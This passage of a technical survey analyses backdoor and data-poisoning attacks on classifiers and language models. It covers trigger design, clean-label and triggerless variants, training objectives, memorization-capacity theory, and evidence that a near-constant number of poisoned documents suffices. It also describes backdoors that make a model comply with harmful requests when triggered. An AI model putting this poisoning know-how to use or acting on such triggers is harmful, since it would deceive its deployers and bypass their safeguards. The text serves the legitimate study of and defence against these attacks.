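A few triggered emails in the validation set barely change the measured accuracy. Suppose the company sets a\* at 97% and tests the filter on 1,000 emails, five of which are spam containing t. If the filter is 98% accurate on clean mail and gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls to about 97.5% and it still passes. A larger validation set of the same sort of mail doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of a_clean more precise but leaves the share of triggered emails about as small as before.

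A higher threshold is hard to choose. Guo and colleagues describe an early attack on handwritten digit recognition in which the adversary trained the model. The backdoored model was 97.72% accurate on legitimate images, against 97.97% for a clean one, and it gave the target label on 99.2% of the inputs meant to activate the backdoor. Only a threshold between the two accuracies would have rejected the backdoored model and accepted the clean one. A user who had outsourced the training would have no clean model of the same design to help them set that threshold. Even a rejection would not have shown that the model had a backdoor, because a clean model from a slightly worse training run could fall short by as much.

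### Who trains, who deploys and who is harmed

"Victim" can mean the party that trains the system, the party that deploys it, or the party harmed by the attack. In Chen and colleagues' example of face recognition on a company's doors, the same company trains the system, deploys it, and is harmed when an intruder gets in. With the spam filter, the company trains and deploys it, but its users receive the spam. If the company had bought the filter from a vendor, the vendor would have trained it on the poisoned emails. In Gu and colleagues' example of a street-sign detector that reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, the people at risk include other road users, who have no dealings with the trainer or the carmaker.

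A vendor has the training data and can search it, but a company that buys the filter may have only the model, possibly without access to its weights. In the partial-control case, Guo and colleagues allow the defender to combine the knowledge of Alice, who trains the model, and Bob, who uses it. This is reasonable when Alice and Bob work for the same firm, but otherwise it requires the vendor to share its training data with customers.

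A single model can also pass between several parties. In the pipeline of Li, Sun and colleagues, victims train models on poisoned data and then put them on sharing and sales platforms. Each victim thus unknowingly supplies a backdoored model to someone else.

The user may also train the model after receiving it. In a second scenario, Gu and colleagues consider a user who downloads a backdoored model and retrains part of it on clean data for a new task. They made a backdoored classifier for American traffic signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. When the trigger was present, accuracy on the Swedish signs dropped by 25% on average. The user in this scenario controls the retraining, but the adversary inserted the backdoor before the user was involved.

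Language-model papers from 2026 differ on which of these people is the victim. In *BadLLM-TG*, the user downloads poisoned data and trains on it, as in the standard definition. In Li, Han and colleagues' threat model, the adversary publishes a finished backdoored model on a public platform and cannot control what anyone does with it afterwards. The adversary may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, and the paper also discusses attacks that edit the weights directly. Either way, the adversary inserts the backdoor before the victim is involved, and the victim only chooses and deploys a model. *BadJudge* (2025) covers both situations by varying the adversary's access.

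Before release, this adversary also measures the attack success rate and checks that the model still performs well enough on ordinary tasks that people will want to adopt it. In *BadNets*, the user sets an accuracy threshold, but here the adversary has to guess what downstream users will expect.

The assumption that the adversary controls the weights is weaker for an open-weight model than it was for a filter on a company's own servers. Vassilev and colleagues count access to open weights as a form of model control, and anyone can download such a model and edit a copy. The edit harms nobody until a victim loads that copy instead of the original, so the adversary's main difficulty is getting people to use the edited copy.

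In Li, Han and colleagues' threat model, the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Anyone who knows the trigger can add it to such a request and get the answer they want. The developer who deployed the model is the victim in the technical sense, but the answer may be used to harm people outside the conversation.

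## Generation: the trigger set, the target labels and the poisoned examples

The poisoned set in the three-stage definition pairs each triggered input with the target label:

$$\tilde{D}' = \{(A(x_i, t),\, k) \;:\; (x_i, y_i) \in D'\}$$

For the spam filter, the symbols might have these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| T | the triggers the adversary can choose from | three odd phrases, t₁, t₂ and t₃, that ordinary emails lack |
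| t | the chosen trigger | t₁ |
| A(x, t) | input x with trigger t added | email x with t₁ as an extra last line |
| K | the targets the adversary can choose from | "spam" and "legitimate" |
| k | the chosen target | "legitimate" |
| D′ | the clean examples to be poisoned | 100 correctly labelled spam emails out of 10,000 |
| D̃′ | the poisoned set | the same 100 emails, each ending in t₁ and labelled "legitimate" |

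Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the trigger function as a map from X × T to X, where X is the set of possible inputs, so an email with a trigger must still be an email. For images, their trigger is a pair (m, p). The pattern p contains the new pixels, and the mask m is 1 where they replace the picture and 0 where the picture stays as it was:

$$A(x, t) = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

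The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger's position is part of t in this formula but part of A in the spam example. Either convention works, but moving a pattern makes it a different trigger only if position is part of t.

T can contain a different trigger for each input. In Nguyen and Tran's own attack, the trigger for an image x is t = g(x), so the adversary chooses a function g instead of a single t, and T contains everything g can produce. They tested this on three image datasets, in a setting where the adversary also trains the model. The model assigned the target label to more than 99% of images carrying their own trigger. When an image carried a trigger made for a different image, the model classified it correctly 88% to 97% of the time.

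### What makes something a trigger

Tong and colleagues' definition puts no conditions on T or A. Suppose A(x, t) deletes the text of a spam email and pastes in a genuine receipt. The filter classifies the result as legitimate, and the attack success rate is 100%, but that classification is correct, so the adversary has achieved nothing.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, rule this out with what they call a patch function, which does the work of A with the trigger already chosen. Let h\* be the true labeller, a function that gives the correct label for every input. A patch function is fully consistent with h\* if

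$$h^{*}(\text{patch}(x)) = h^{*}(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The patch can be visible, but it must not change the input's correct label. A spam email with an odd phrase at the end is still spam, so a filter that passes it makes the error the adversary wants.

They also define a weaker condition. A patch function is 1 − β consistent if it preserves the correct label with probability 1 − β on inputs drawn from the data distribution. Even with β = 0, it may change the correct label of inputs that never occur in practice. Most of their results use β = 0.

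Their example is a linear classifier. Suppose that an email is spam exactly when a weighted sum of its features, ⟨w\*, x⟩, is positive. A patch that adds a vector η to the email changes the sum by ⟨w\*, η⟩. If this change is zero, the correct label stays the same for every email. That happens, for instance, when the trigger is a feature with no weight in the true rule. A backdoored filter gives this feature a weight. A small enough patch can also leave the correct label unchanged. If every real email is at least a distance γ from the boundary between the classes, a patch shorter than γ cannot move one across it.

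The same condition separates a backdoor from ordinary instruction following in language models. Switching to French is wrong after three unrelated words but correct after "please answer in French", even though a model could learn either behavior from similar training examples. Open-ended text rarely has a single correct label, so the condition has to be looser and require only that adding the trigger not change which answers would be acceptable.

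A trigger must be consistent, but consistency alone does not make something a trigger. Manoj and Blum include the identity function, which changes nothing, in every class of patch functions, and it is trivially consistent. Many harmless phrases are also consistent without being triggers for any model. In the standard definition, t is the trigger because the adversary chose it and built the poisoned set around it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports trigger-like patterns in models that nobody had poisoned, and these differ from t because no adversary chose them.

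A trigger must also be rare. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) treats a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks, its main task and the adversary's. The two tasks require different outputs on inputs with the trigger, so the model can do well on both only if few of the inputs it normally receives contain the trigger. If t were a greeting that appears in half of all spam, the filter would let half of all spam through, and the company would soon notice.

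### Matching targets to triggers

The formula for the poisoned set uses the true label yᵢ to identify a clean example, then replaces it with the same label k in every poisoned example. This is enough for the spam filter, where the adversary wants one output, but many published backdoors have targets that vary.

In an "all-to-all" attack, the target depends on the true label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* includes one on handwritten digits, in which the model should read a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5, and a triggered 9 as a 0. Here T contains one pattern and K contains all ten digits. A backdoor that subtracts one from each digit would have the same T and K, so the two sets don't determine what the backdoor does.

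Other attacks apply only to some classes. The same paper defines a successful backdoor as one that makes the model misclassify inputs from a source class as a target class. In its traffic-sign experiment, the source class is stop signs, the target class is speed limits, and the trigger is an image of a sticky note. The definition doesn't cover a yield sign with the note, so a model could classify that sign correctly or as a speed limit and still fit the definition.

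An adversary may also use several triggers. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on classification tasks with three trigger phrases, first separately and then together. Each phrase's success rate with the other two present was within two percentage points of its rate alone. One phrase, for instance, succeeded 89.45% of the time alone and 88.21% with the others. Each trigger had 150 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, a rate of 3%, so the combined rate was about 9%. A poisoning rate is therefore ambiguous unless it is identified as per trigger or total.

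Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave each of eight triggers a different behaviour. Someone who knew all the triggers and behaviours, but not which went together, would still have 8! = 40,320 possible pairings to consider.

The definition therefore needs a rule that assigns targets, as well as the two sets. Write this rule as κ (kappa), a function of the clean input, its true label and the trigger. The poisoned set becomes

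$$\tilde{D}' = \{(A(x_i, t_i),\; \kappa(x_i, y_i, t_i)) \;:\; (x_i, y_i) \in D'\}$$

where tᵢ is the trigger for example i. The standard definition is the case where tᵢ = t and κ = k throughout. For the digits, κ is y + 1, with 9 going to 0. For the traffic signs, κ is "speed limit" when y is "stop sign". If the adversary wants the note to have no effect on other signs, κ is simply y for them. With several triggers, κ also records which behaviour belongs to which.

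Most of κ already exists in the literature. In 2017, Gu and colleagues used a function l(x) that lets the desired output vary with the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a function ν(x, y) that takes an input and its correct label and returns the backdoor label. They handle several triggers by giving each its own trigger function and backdoor task. They also point out that a backdoored model has the same set of outputs for its main and backdoor tasks, so every target must be something the model could output anyway. For example, a backdoor can't make a filter with two labels output a third, such as "urgent".

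Within that limit, κ can be complex. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacks, a model that counts the faces in a photograph covertly identifies particular people when the trigger is present. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack on image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. The adversary changes the labels only for the pixels of a chosen object and leaves the rest correct. No single fixed k could express this target, because most of it is the correct label map for that image.

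Tong and colleagues write "trigger(s)" and "target label(s)", but their formula allows for several triggers and only one target label, because t ranges over all of T while k stays fixed. Read literally, the formula adds each trigger separately to every chosen email, so three phrases and 100 emails would give 300 poisoned emails, all labelled "legitimate".

### Targets for generated text

An adversary who backdoors a text-generating model usually wants a kind of output rather than a specific one. For example, a backdoor might make the model continue English passages in German. Each poisoned training example contains one German continuation, but a new passage has countless possible continuations, and the model will almost never produce the exact one written in advance. If success required an exact match, even a backdoor that worked every time would score close to zero.

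The target therefore becomes a class of outputs, which the adversary needs a function V to define. V returns 1 if output o counts as the wanted behaviour for input x and trigger t, and 0 otherwise. The label in each poisoned example is one text for which V returns 1.

Bouger and colleagues test their eight backdoors in four ways. For the two that switch language, a language identifier checks whether the output is French or German. For the two that produce a fixed sentence, a program searches the output for that exact string. Two others control letter case, and the output passes if all its letters are capitals, or all lower case. The last two steer the text towards describing something good or bad, and a sentiment classifier judges the result.

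The meaning of the attack success rate depends on V. A string search gives a clear answer, but a sentiment classifier makes mistakes, so two researchers who test the same model with different classifiers may get different success rates. Some passages would also have had a cheerful continuation without the trigger.

A text target can also depend on the correct answer. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in speech-recognition models with three kinds of target: a fixed phrase in place of the transcript, the correct transcript with an instruction appended, and the correct transcript with its meaning negated. For negation, κ adds a "not" to the correct transcript or removes one. This rule leaves some sentences unchanged, and Krčo and colleagues exclude them from both the poisoned set and the evaluation, because a target identical to the correct transcript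 can't show whether the backdoor worked.

### Cases that strain the definition

Several published backdoor attacks fit the poisoned-set formula poorly or not at all. In this table, x is an unmodified input and x′ is an input the adversary has altered beyond adding a trigger.

| Case | What the model trains on | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A(x, t) with label k, usually wrong | t in the input |
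| Clean-label | x′ with t added and label k, which looks right | t in the input |
| Natural feature | x, which already contains t, with the wrong label k | t in the input, though perhaps nobody added it |
| "Triggerless" | x with label k, while chosen neurons are switched off | the same neurons being off |
| Hidden trigger | x′ without a visible t and with label k, which looks right | t in the input |
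| Trigger shift | A(x, t₁) with label k | t₂ in the input |

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) calls an attack label-consistent if every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human. "Clean-label" is the more common name. The poisoned-set formula covers such attacks if D′ contains only examples whose true label is already k. For the spam filter, the adversary would add t to 100 legitimate emails and leave their labels as "legitimate".

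But this simple version hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, only one class had a success rate above 50%, even at 25% poisoning. The model can already predict the label from the ordinary content of a correctly labelled image, so learning the trigger barely lowers the loss. Successful clean-label attacks also alter the images in other ways, so the poisoned input is no longer A(x, t) for a clean x.

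Clean-label attacks also conflict with Manoj and Blum's framework, although it starts from the same spam-filter example. Their adversary must give every poisoned example an incorrect label. They use this condition to define the adversary's goal, so their results don't automatically apply to attacks with correct labels.

The definition also assumes that the adversary sets the labels. In the weakest setting that Tong and colleagues consider, the adversary posts text on websites in the hope that developers will collect it for training a judge model. The adversary controls neither the score nor which pages the developers use, and can only write a response that includes the trigger and is good enough to earn a top score. It therefore predicts k instead of assigning it. Tong and colleagues found that this attack still inflated the judge's scores by 20%. In the spam example, this adversary would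 send the company pleasant newsletters containing t, which the company's own staff would correctly label "legitimate".

### Triggers that nobody adds

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built poisoned sets by searching public image collections for photographs that already showed two objects together and changing only the labels. In their example, photographs of a table with a pencil on it get the label "chair", and the pencil becomes the trigger. They used existing photographs because staging such scenes is slow; one earlier dataset for face recognition needed more than 3,000 new photographs.

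The function A has no role in this kind of generation. The adversary needs a way to recognise the trigger, such as the predicate P(x) from *BadNets*, and can write the poisoned set as

$$\tilde{D}' = \{(x_i,\, k) \;:\; (x_i, y_i) \in D',\; P(x_i) = 1\}$$

Wenger and colleagues nevertheless introduce poisoned inputs in the usual notation, as a benign input plus a trigger, which doesn't describe their own method.

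Researchers often call such triggers semantic. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) lists green cars, cars with racing stripes, and two particular objects appearing together. All of these can satisfy Manoj and Blum's condition, since a green car, for example, is still a car.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov express the difference in terms of sets. Inputs with an artificial pattern added by the adversary lie outside the set of ordinary inputs, whereas a semantic trigger is already present in some ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a model classifies every review containing a certain name as positive. The adversary may have used a trigger function to make training examples but doesn't need to modify any input afterwards. A reviewer who mentions the name may activate the backdoor without knowing it exists.

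Krčo and colleagues' trigger is one person's natural voice. The adversary fine-tunes a speech model to behave differently when that person speaks, and has no access to the person's later recordings. The correct transcript does not depend on who is speaking, so the voice satisfies the consistency condition. However, "clean input" becomes ambiguous, because an unmodified recording of this person still contains the trigger. Clean accuracy therefore has to be measured only on inputs without the trigger, rather than on all unmodified inputs.

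### The "triggerless" backdoor

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) presents a backdoor that any ordinary input can activate. It relies on dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The adversary controls the training and teaches the model to output the target label k whenever certain neurons are off. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but this adversary leaves it on at a very low rate, so those neurons occasionally switch off and the model outputs k.

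If each neuron has probability R of being off, and the adversary has chosen n neurons in one layer, then each query activates the backdoor with probability Rⁿ. Salem and colleagues mostly used one neuron and R = 0.001. The chance of at least one activation in q queries should then be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{q}$$

which is 39% for 500 queries, 78% for 1,500 and 92% for 2,500. On a dataset of small photographs, they measured about 46%, 80% and 92%.

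This attack has no T, no A and no set of triggered inputs. The poisoned pairs are ordinary inputs with the label k, and they implant the backdoor only in combination with the network's state during training. Still, "triggerless" is accurate only if a trigger must be part of the input. If we write the model as f(x, r; Θ), where r records which neurons are off, the backdoor depends on a feature of r just as a standard backdoor depends on a feature of x. Salem and colleagues also describe an adversary who fixes the random seed and counts the queries, and who can therefore predict r and know exactly when the backdoor will activate.

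Krčo and colleagues mention another trigger outside the input, from 2026 work in which fine-tuning a model activates the backdoor. The definition could cover both cases if T could contain conditions on the model or its surroundings, but A, which takes an input and returns an input, would also have to change.

### Triggers that never appear in training

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, describe poisoned images that have correct labels and do not visibly contain the trigger. The adversary uses the trigger to prepare these images but keeps it secret until the model is in use. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar attack on text, called "no-overlap", in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words. In both cases, no poisoned example satisfies x̃ = A(x, t), but t still activates the finished model.

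In other attacks the training data do contain a trigger, but a different one activates the model. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, study image classifiers whose training data contain a single trigger, the "anchor". After deployment, the adversary uses a family of other triggers that excludes the anchor. They measure how much is lost in the change:

$$\text{gap} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{anchor}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{family}}\big)$$

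If the anchor had a success rate of 95% and the family averaged 91%, the gap would be four percentage points. An attack generalises under this definition when the family's success rate is high and the gap is small.

The poisoned-set formula describes Feng and colleagues' training data, with the anchor as t. Their attack departs from the definition at activation, which requires the same t to reappear. The "inductive backdoors" that Betley and colleagues described in late 2025 also fit this requirement poorly, since their trigger need not appear in the training data.

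To cover these cases, a definition needs two trigger sets, one for the triggers in the training data and one for those the adversary uses later. In the standard definition, each set contains only t. In Feng and colleagues' setting, the two sets share no triggers, and in a hidden-trigger attack, the first set is empty. In both cases, the later triggers still work because of the poisoned examples, even though none of those triggers was in the training data.

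## Insertion: how training on the poisoned data creates the backdoor

Tong and colleagues, like Li, Sun and colleagues, define the training objective as C(Θ) + B(Θ), where C(Θ) is the average loss on the N clean training examples and B(Θ) is the average loss on the P poisoned ones. This sum represents what the adversary wants from the spam filter reasonably well, but it poorly describes how the company trains the filter.

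### One average or two

Suppose the company trains on 10,000 clean emails and 100 poisoned ones. In the published objective, each clean email has a weight of 1/10,000 and each poisoned email a weight of 1/100, which is 100 times as much. Together, the 100 poisoned emails have half of the total weight.

Ordinary training software makes no such division. It averages the loss over every example in the dataset:

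$$\frac{1}{N+P}\left[\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\right] \;=\; (1-\rho)\,C(\Theta)+\rho\,B(\Theta), \qquad \rho=\frac{P}{N+P}$$

Here ρ (rho) is the poisoning rate. All 10,100 emails have the same weight, so the poisoned ones make up 0.99% of the objective instead of 50%.

The company could not minimise the published objective, because it would need to know which emails to put in the second average, and an unknowing victim by definition does not know this.

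If some setting of the parameters minimises both C and B, it also minimises every positively weighted sum of the two, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the result. The weights matter when the clean and poisoned examples conflict, so that no setting minimises both. For example, suppose that 150 of the company's clean emails are spam that happens to contain t, and that the filter can't distinguish them from the 100 poisoned ones. With cross-entropy loss, the filter does best on these 250 emails by giving "legitimate" a probability equal to that label's weighted share of them. In pooled training the share is 100/250, or 40%, so the filter blocks spam containing t and the attack fails. The published objective gives the poisoned emails a total weight of 1 and the 150 clean ones a total weight of 0.015. This raises the probability to 98.5%, so the formula predicts a working backdoor where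 pooled training would produce none.

Experiments generally seem to use pooled training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* writes the objective as a single sum over the combined data, and its main experiments use 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the same proportion as in the spam example. Tong and colleagues list ordinary supervised fine-tuning among their training settings, with no separate weight for poisoned examples. The body of their paper also contains the two-average formula, but the adversary does the minimising there, while the unknowing victim does it in the appendix.

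Two papers put the weights into the formula explicitly. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) multiply the backdoor loss by a number λ (lambda), which they say "controls backdoor strength". In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) weight the clean average by 1 − α and the poisoned average by α. In both papers the adversary supplies the finished model, so it can set these weights as it likes.

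| Objective | Share of the total weight on poisoned examples | In the spam example | Who can minimise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two averages (Tong and colleagues; Li, Sun and colleagues) | 1/2 | 50% | someone who knows which examples are poisoned |
| Pooled (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*) | ρ | 0.99% | anyone who has the mixed dataset |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | λ/(1 + λ) | depends on λ | an adversary who controls training |
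| Wei and colleagues | α | depends on α | an adversary who controls training |

The entry for Mahmoud and colleagues assumes that each loss is averaged over its own group. Their formula doesn't make this clear, because it takes one expectation over the combined dataset.

Read literally, the published formula describes the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*, who can treat poisoned examples separately from clean ones. The pooled objective is the right one for an adversary who controls only the data.

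### Why one per cent can be enough

Pooled training gives every email the same weight, so emails with a higher loss contribute more to the average. Suppose that 1% of the emails are poisoned, and that a filter which ignores t has an average loss of 0.05 on clean mail and gives each poisoned email only a 1% probability of being legitimate. The loss on each poisoned email is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. The clean emails then contribute about 0.050 to the overall average and the poisoned ones about 0.046. The poisoned emails therefore account for nearly half of the loss, and training can remove most of their share by making the filter respond to t.

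A low loss on the poisoned set does not guarantee a backdoor, because a flexible enough filter could memorise the 100 poisoned emails one by one and still block new spam that contains t. For the attack to work, some setting of the parameters must fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, and the setting that training finds must generalise to triggered emails that were not in the training set. Manoj and Blum formalise both requirements.

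### A formal goal for the adversary

The setting is a classification problem with two labels. The learner picks a classifier from a fixed collection H, called the hypothesis class, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given design. The true labeller h\* belongs to H, and emails come from a distribution 𝒟. The adversary chooses a target label k, a patch function (a trigger function with its trigger already fixed) and a number m. It then draws m random emails whose true label is not k, patches them, labels them k and adds them to the training set.

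The adversary achieves its goal if three conditions hold:

- Every poisoned example has the label k, and this label is wrong.
- Some classifier in H makes no errors on the clean and poisoned training examples combined.
- However many clean examples the learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, empirical risk minimisation on the combined set produces a classifier ĥ such that

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x))=k \;\big|\; h^{*}(x)\neq k\big]\;\geq\;1-\varepsilon_{adv}$$

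The last condition requires an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε_adv on new emails. This rate covers only emails whose true label is not k, so a legitimate email that contains t and passes the filter does not count as a success. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of the training data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj's doctoral thesis, relates this to "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework that requires a learner to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In a backdoor attack, the adversary makes the learner meet this requirement for the wrong rule, which is that emails containing t have label k.

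None of the three conditions covers accuracy on clean emails. If the company had no clean emails, a filter that labeled everything legitimate would satisfy them. Manoj and Blum derive clean accuracy separately, from the fact that a classifier that makes no errors on enough clean examples will probably make few errors on new clean emails. Their theorem for linear classifiers therefore has separate minimum sizes for the clean and poisoned sets.

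### Memorization capacity

Whether the adversary can succeed depends on how much room H has left over after learning the real task. Manoj and Blum measure this room by what they call memorization capacity. Take r separate, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to X_r. The class can memorise these sets on top of h\* if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, H contains a classifier ĥ that

- gives every input in each set the label assigned to that set, and
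- agrees with h\* on inputs drawn from 𝒟 with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest r for which such sets exist. It measures how much flexibility the class H has left once the classifier has to get the real data right. It can't exceed the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of total flexibility, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

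For backdoors, the relevant sets are those a patch can produce. With k = "legitimate", each patch function turns the set of all possible spam emails into a set of triggered spam emails. Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about the memorization capacity for such sets.

**If the capacity is at least one, an attack exists.** There is a patch function with which the adversary achieves its goal, using a number of poisoned examples of the order of

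$$m \;\approx\; \frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{adv}}$$

To see why, suppose H contains a classifier that is right on all real mail and labels all triggered spam legitimate. That classifier makes no errors on the combined training set, so empirical risk minimisation must also return a classifier that makes none, though possibly a different one. The returned classifier therefore fits all m random triggered emails perfectly. A standard result in learning theory says that if m is large enough relative to the flexibility of H, any classifier that fits m random examples perfectly will probably do well on new examples from the same source. With a large enough m, the returned classifier will therefore probably let through most new triggered spam.

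**If the capacity is zero, no attack can achieve the goal.** Any classifier that labels all triggered spam as legitimate must then misclassify some real mail. With enough clean training data, the training set will include an email of the kind it misclassifies, so the backdoored classifier will no longer have zero error on that set. The attack therefore fails, because the goal requires it to work however much clean data the learner has.

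The impossibility result doesn't cover attacks that work only when the company has little clean data, or attacks that slightly reduce the filter's clean accuracy. Many published attacks reduce accuracy somewhat, including the early attack on handwritten digits.

Manoj and Blum also show that a capacity of at least r lets the adversary carry out r attacks at once, each with its own patch function.

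### Data on a line in a plane

The simplest example is a linear classifier with two features. Let a measure how spam-like an email's wording is, and let b be 1 if the email contains t and 0 if it doesn't. Real emails never contain t, so they all have b = 0 and lie on a line in the plane. Suppose that spam has a between 1 and 5, and legitimate mail has a between −5 and −1. The classifier calculates

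$$w_1 a + w_2 b$$

and calls the email spam if the result is positive.

A filter without a backdoor would have weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But b is always zero on real mail, so w₂ has no effect there and clean data alone doesn't determine its value. The attacker then adds poisoned emails, which are spam with b = 1 and the label "legitimate". The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −6 fit both the clean and the poisoned emails. An ordinary spam email with a = 5 gets a score of 5, and the filter blocks it. The same email with t gets 5 − 6 = −1, and the filter lets it through. On real mail, the two sets of weights give identical results.

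Manoj and Blum show that if a classifier has d features and the real data occupy only s dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. Here d is 2 and s is 1, so the capacity is at least 1 and an attack exists.

Suppose instead that b is an ordinary feature, such as the rescaled proportion of capital letters, and that real emails are spread over a whole region of the plane. Changing w₂ from 0 to −6 now tilts the boundary between the classes. A real spam email at a = 2, b = 1 would score 2 − 6 = −4, and the filter would let it through. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is zero for linear classifiers of this kind when the data is spread over a convex region.

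Even when the data fill the whole space, a learner can still be vulnerable if it has more flexibility than the real task needs. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch between the two labels a limited number of times across that range. If the true rule switches s times and the learner allows d switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For instance, a rule with one switch, learned by a class that allows five, leaves room for two memorised sets, because flipping the label at an isolated point uses two switches.

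### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover two-label problems where each label applies to at least 2% of the data. They assume that H contains a perfect classifier and that the learner minimizes the training error exactly. The adversary knows the true labeller and the data distribution, and draws its examples from that distribution.

They also require that the trigger never appear in real mail, although Manoj and Blum don't list this as an assumption. Triggered spam is still spam, so the backdoored classifier disagrees with h\* on it. But the definition of memorization capacity allows the two to disagree only on inputs with probability zero. If one ordinary spam email in 10,000 contained t, the condition would fail, even though a backdoored filter would lose almost no accuracy.

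Some real systems come close to these conditions. Large image classifiers can often fit their training data perfectly, including a few wrong labels. Language models in pretraining are much further from them, because a passage of text usually has several reasonable next words and no model can always predict which one follows.

Whether training creates the backdoor also depends on the training rule. Minimising training error alone does not favour short weights over long ones. In the example above, the honest weights (1, 0) have a length of 1, and the backdoored weights (1, −6) have a length of about 6.1. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that limits the length of the weights and requires a clear margin between the classes. If the patch moves an email no further than that margin, and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within the limit can fit them all.

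### Number or rate?

The formula for m does not include N. For a linear filter with 20 features, a success rate of 90% and δ = 5%, it gives about 230 poisoned emails, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If 230 are enough when the company has 10,000 clean emails, then by the theorem they are also enough when it has ten million, although the poisoning rate falls from about 2% to 0.002%. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned share can become vanishingly small, provided the number of poisoned examples is large enough.

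This matters for a company that mixes poisoned mail from outside with a large amount of its own clean mail. The extra clean mail is a defence if the attack's success depends on the share of training mail that is poisoned, but it does little if success depends on the number of poisoned emails.

Many experiments can't settle the question because they keep the dataset size fixed, so the number and rate of poisoned samples rise together. Tong and colleagues' comparison of poisoning rates is one example. Separating the two requires varying the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned data the same.

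### The 2025 pretraining study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work on pretraining had assumed an adversary who controls a fixed percentage of the data, typically 0.1%. That is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so under this assumption the attack would seem to become less practical as models grow.

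The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random and meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

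| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text that each model produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. The attack didn't work with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference.

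In the comparison across sizes, the larger models have more parameters as well as more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, so their size could cancel out a diluting effect of the clean data. The runs on half and double the data avoid this problem, but they vary the clean data only fourfold.

Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence on this point. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, for every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of these refusal examples therefore always matched the number of poisoned ones,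 and only the unrelated, harmless examples increased a hundredfold.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to make it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same training step. The researchers suggest that the number of separate steps containing poisoned data may also matter, which would explain why the number of examples needed is only near-constant.

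These results agree with Manoj and Blum's bound in that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But the bound also depends on the VC dimension, which for neural networks grows with the number of parameters. It would therefore allow the 13-billion-parameter model to need far more poisoned documents than the smallest model, though the larger model didn't need more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound gives a number that is enough, which may be larger than the smallest number that works. But the theorem can't explain why the number stayed the same as the models grew.

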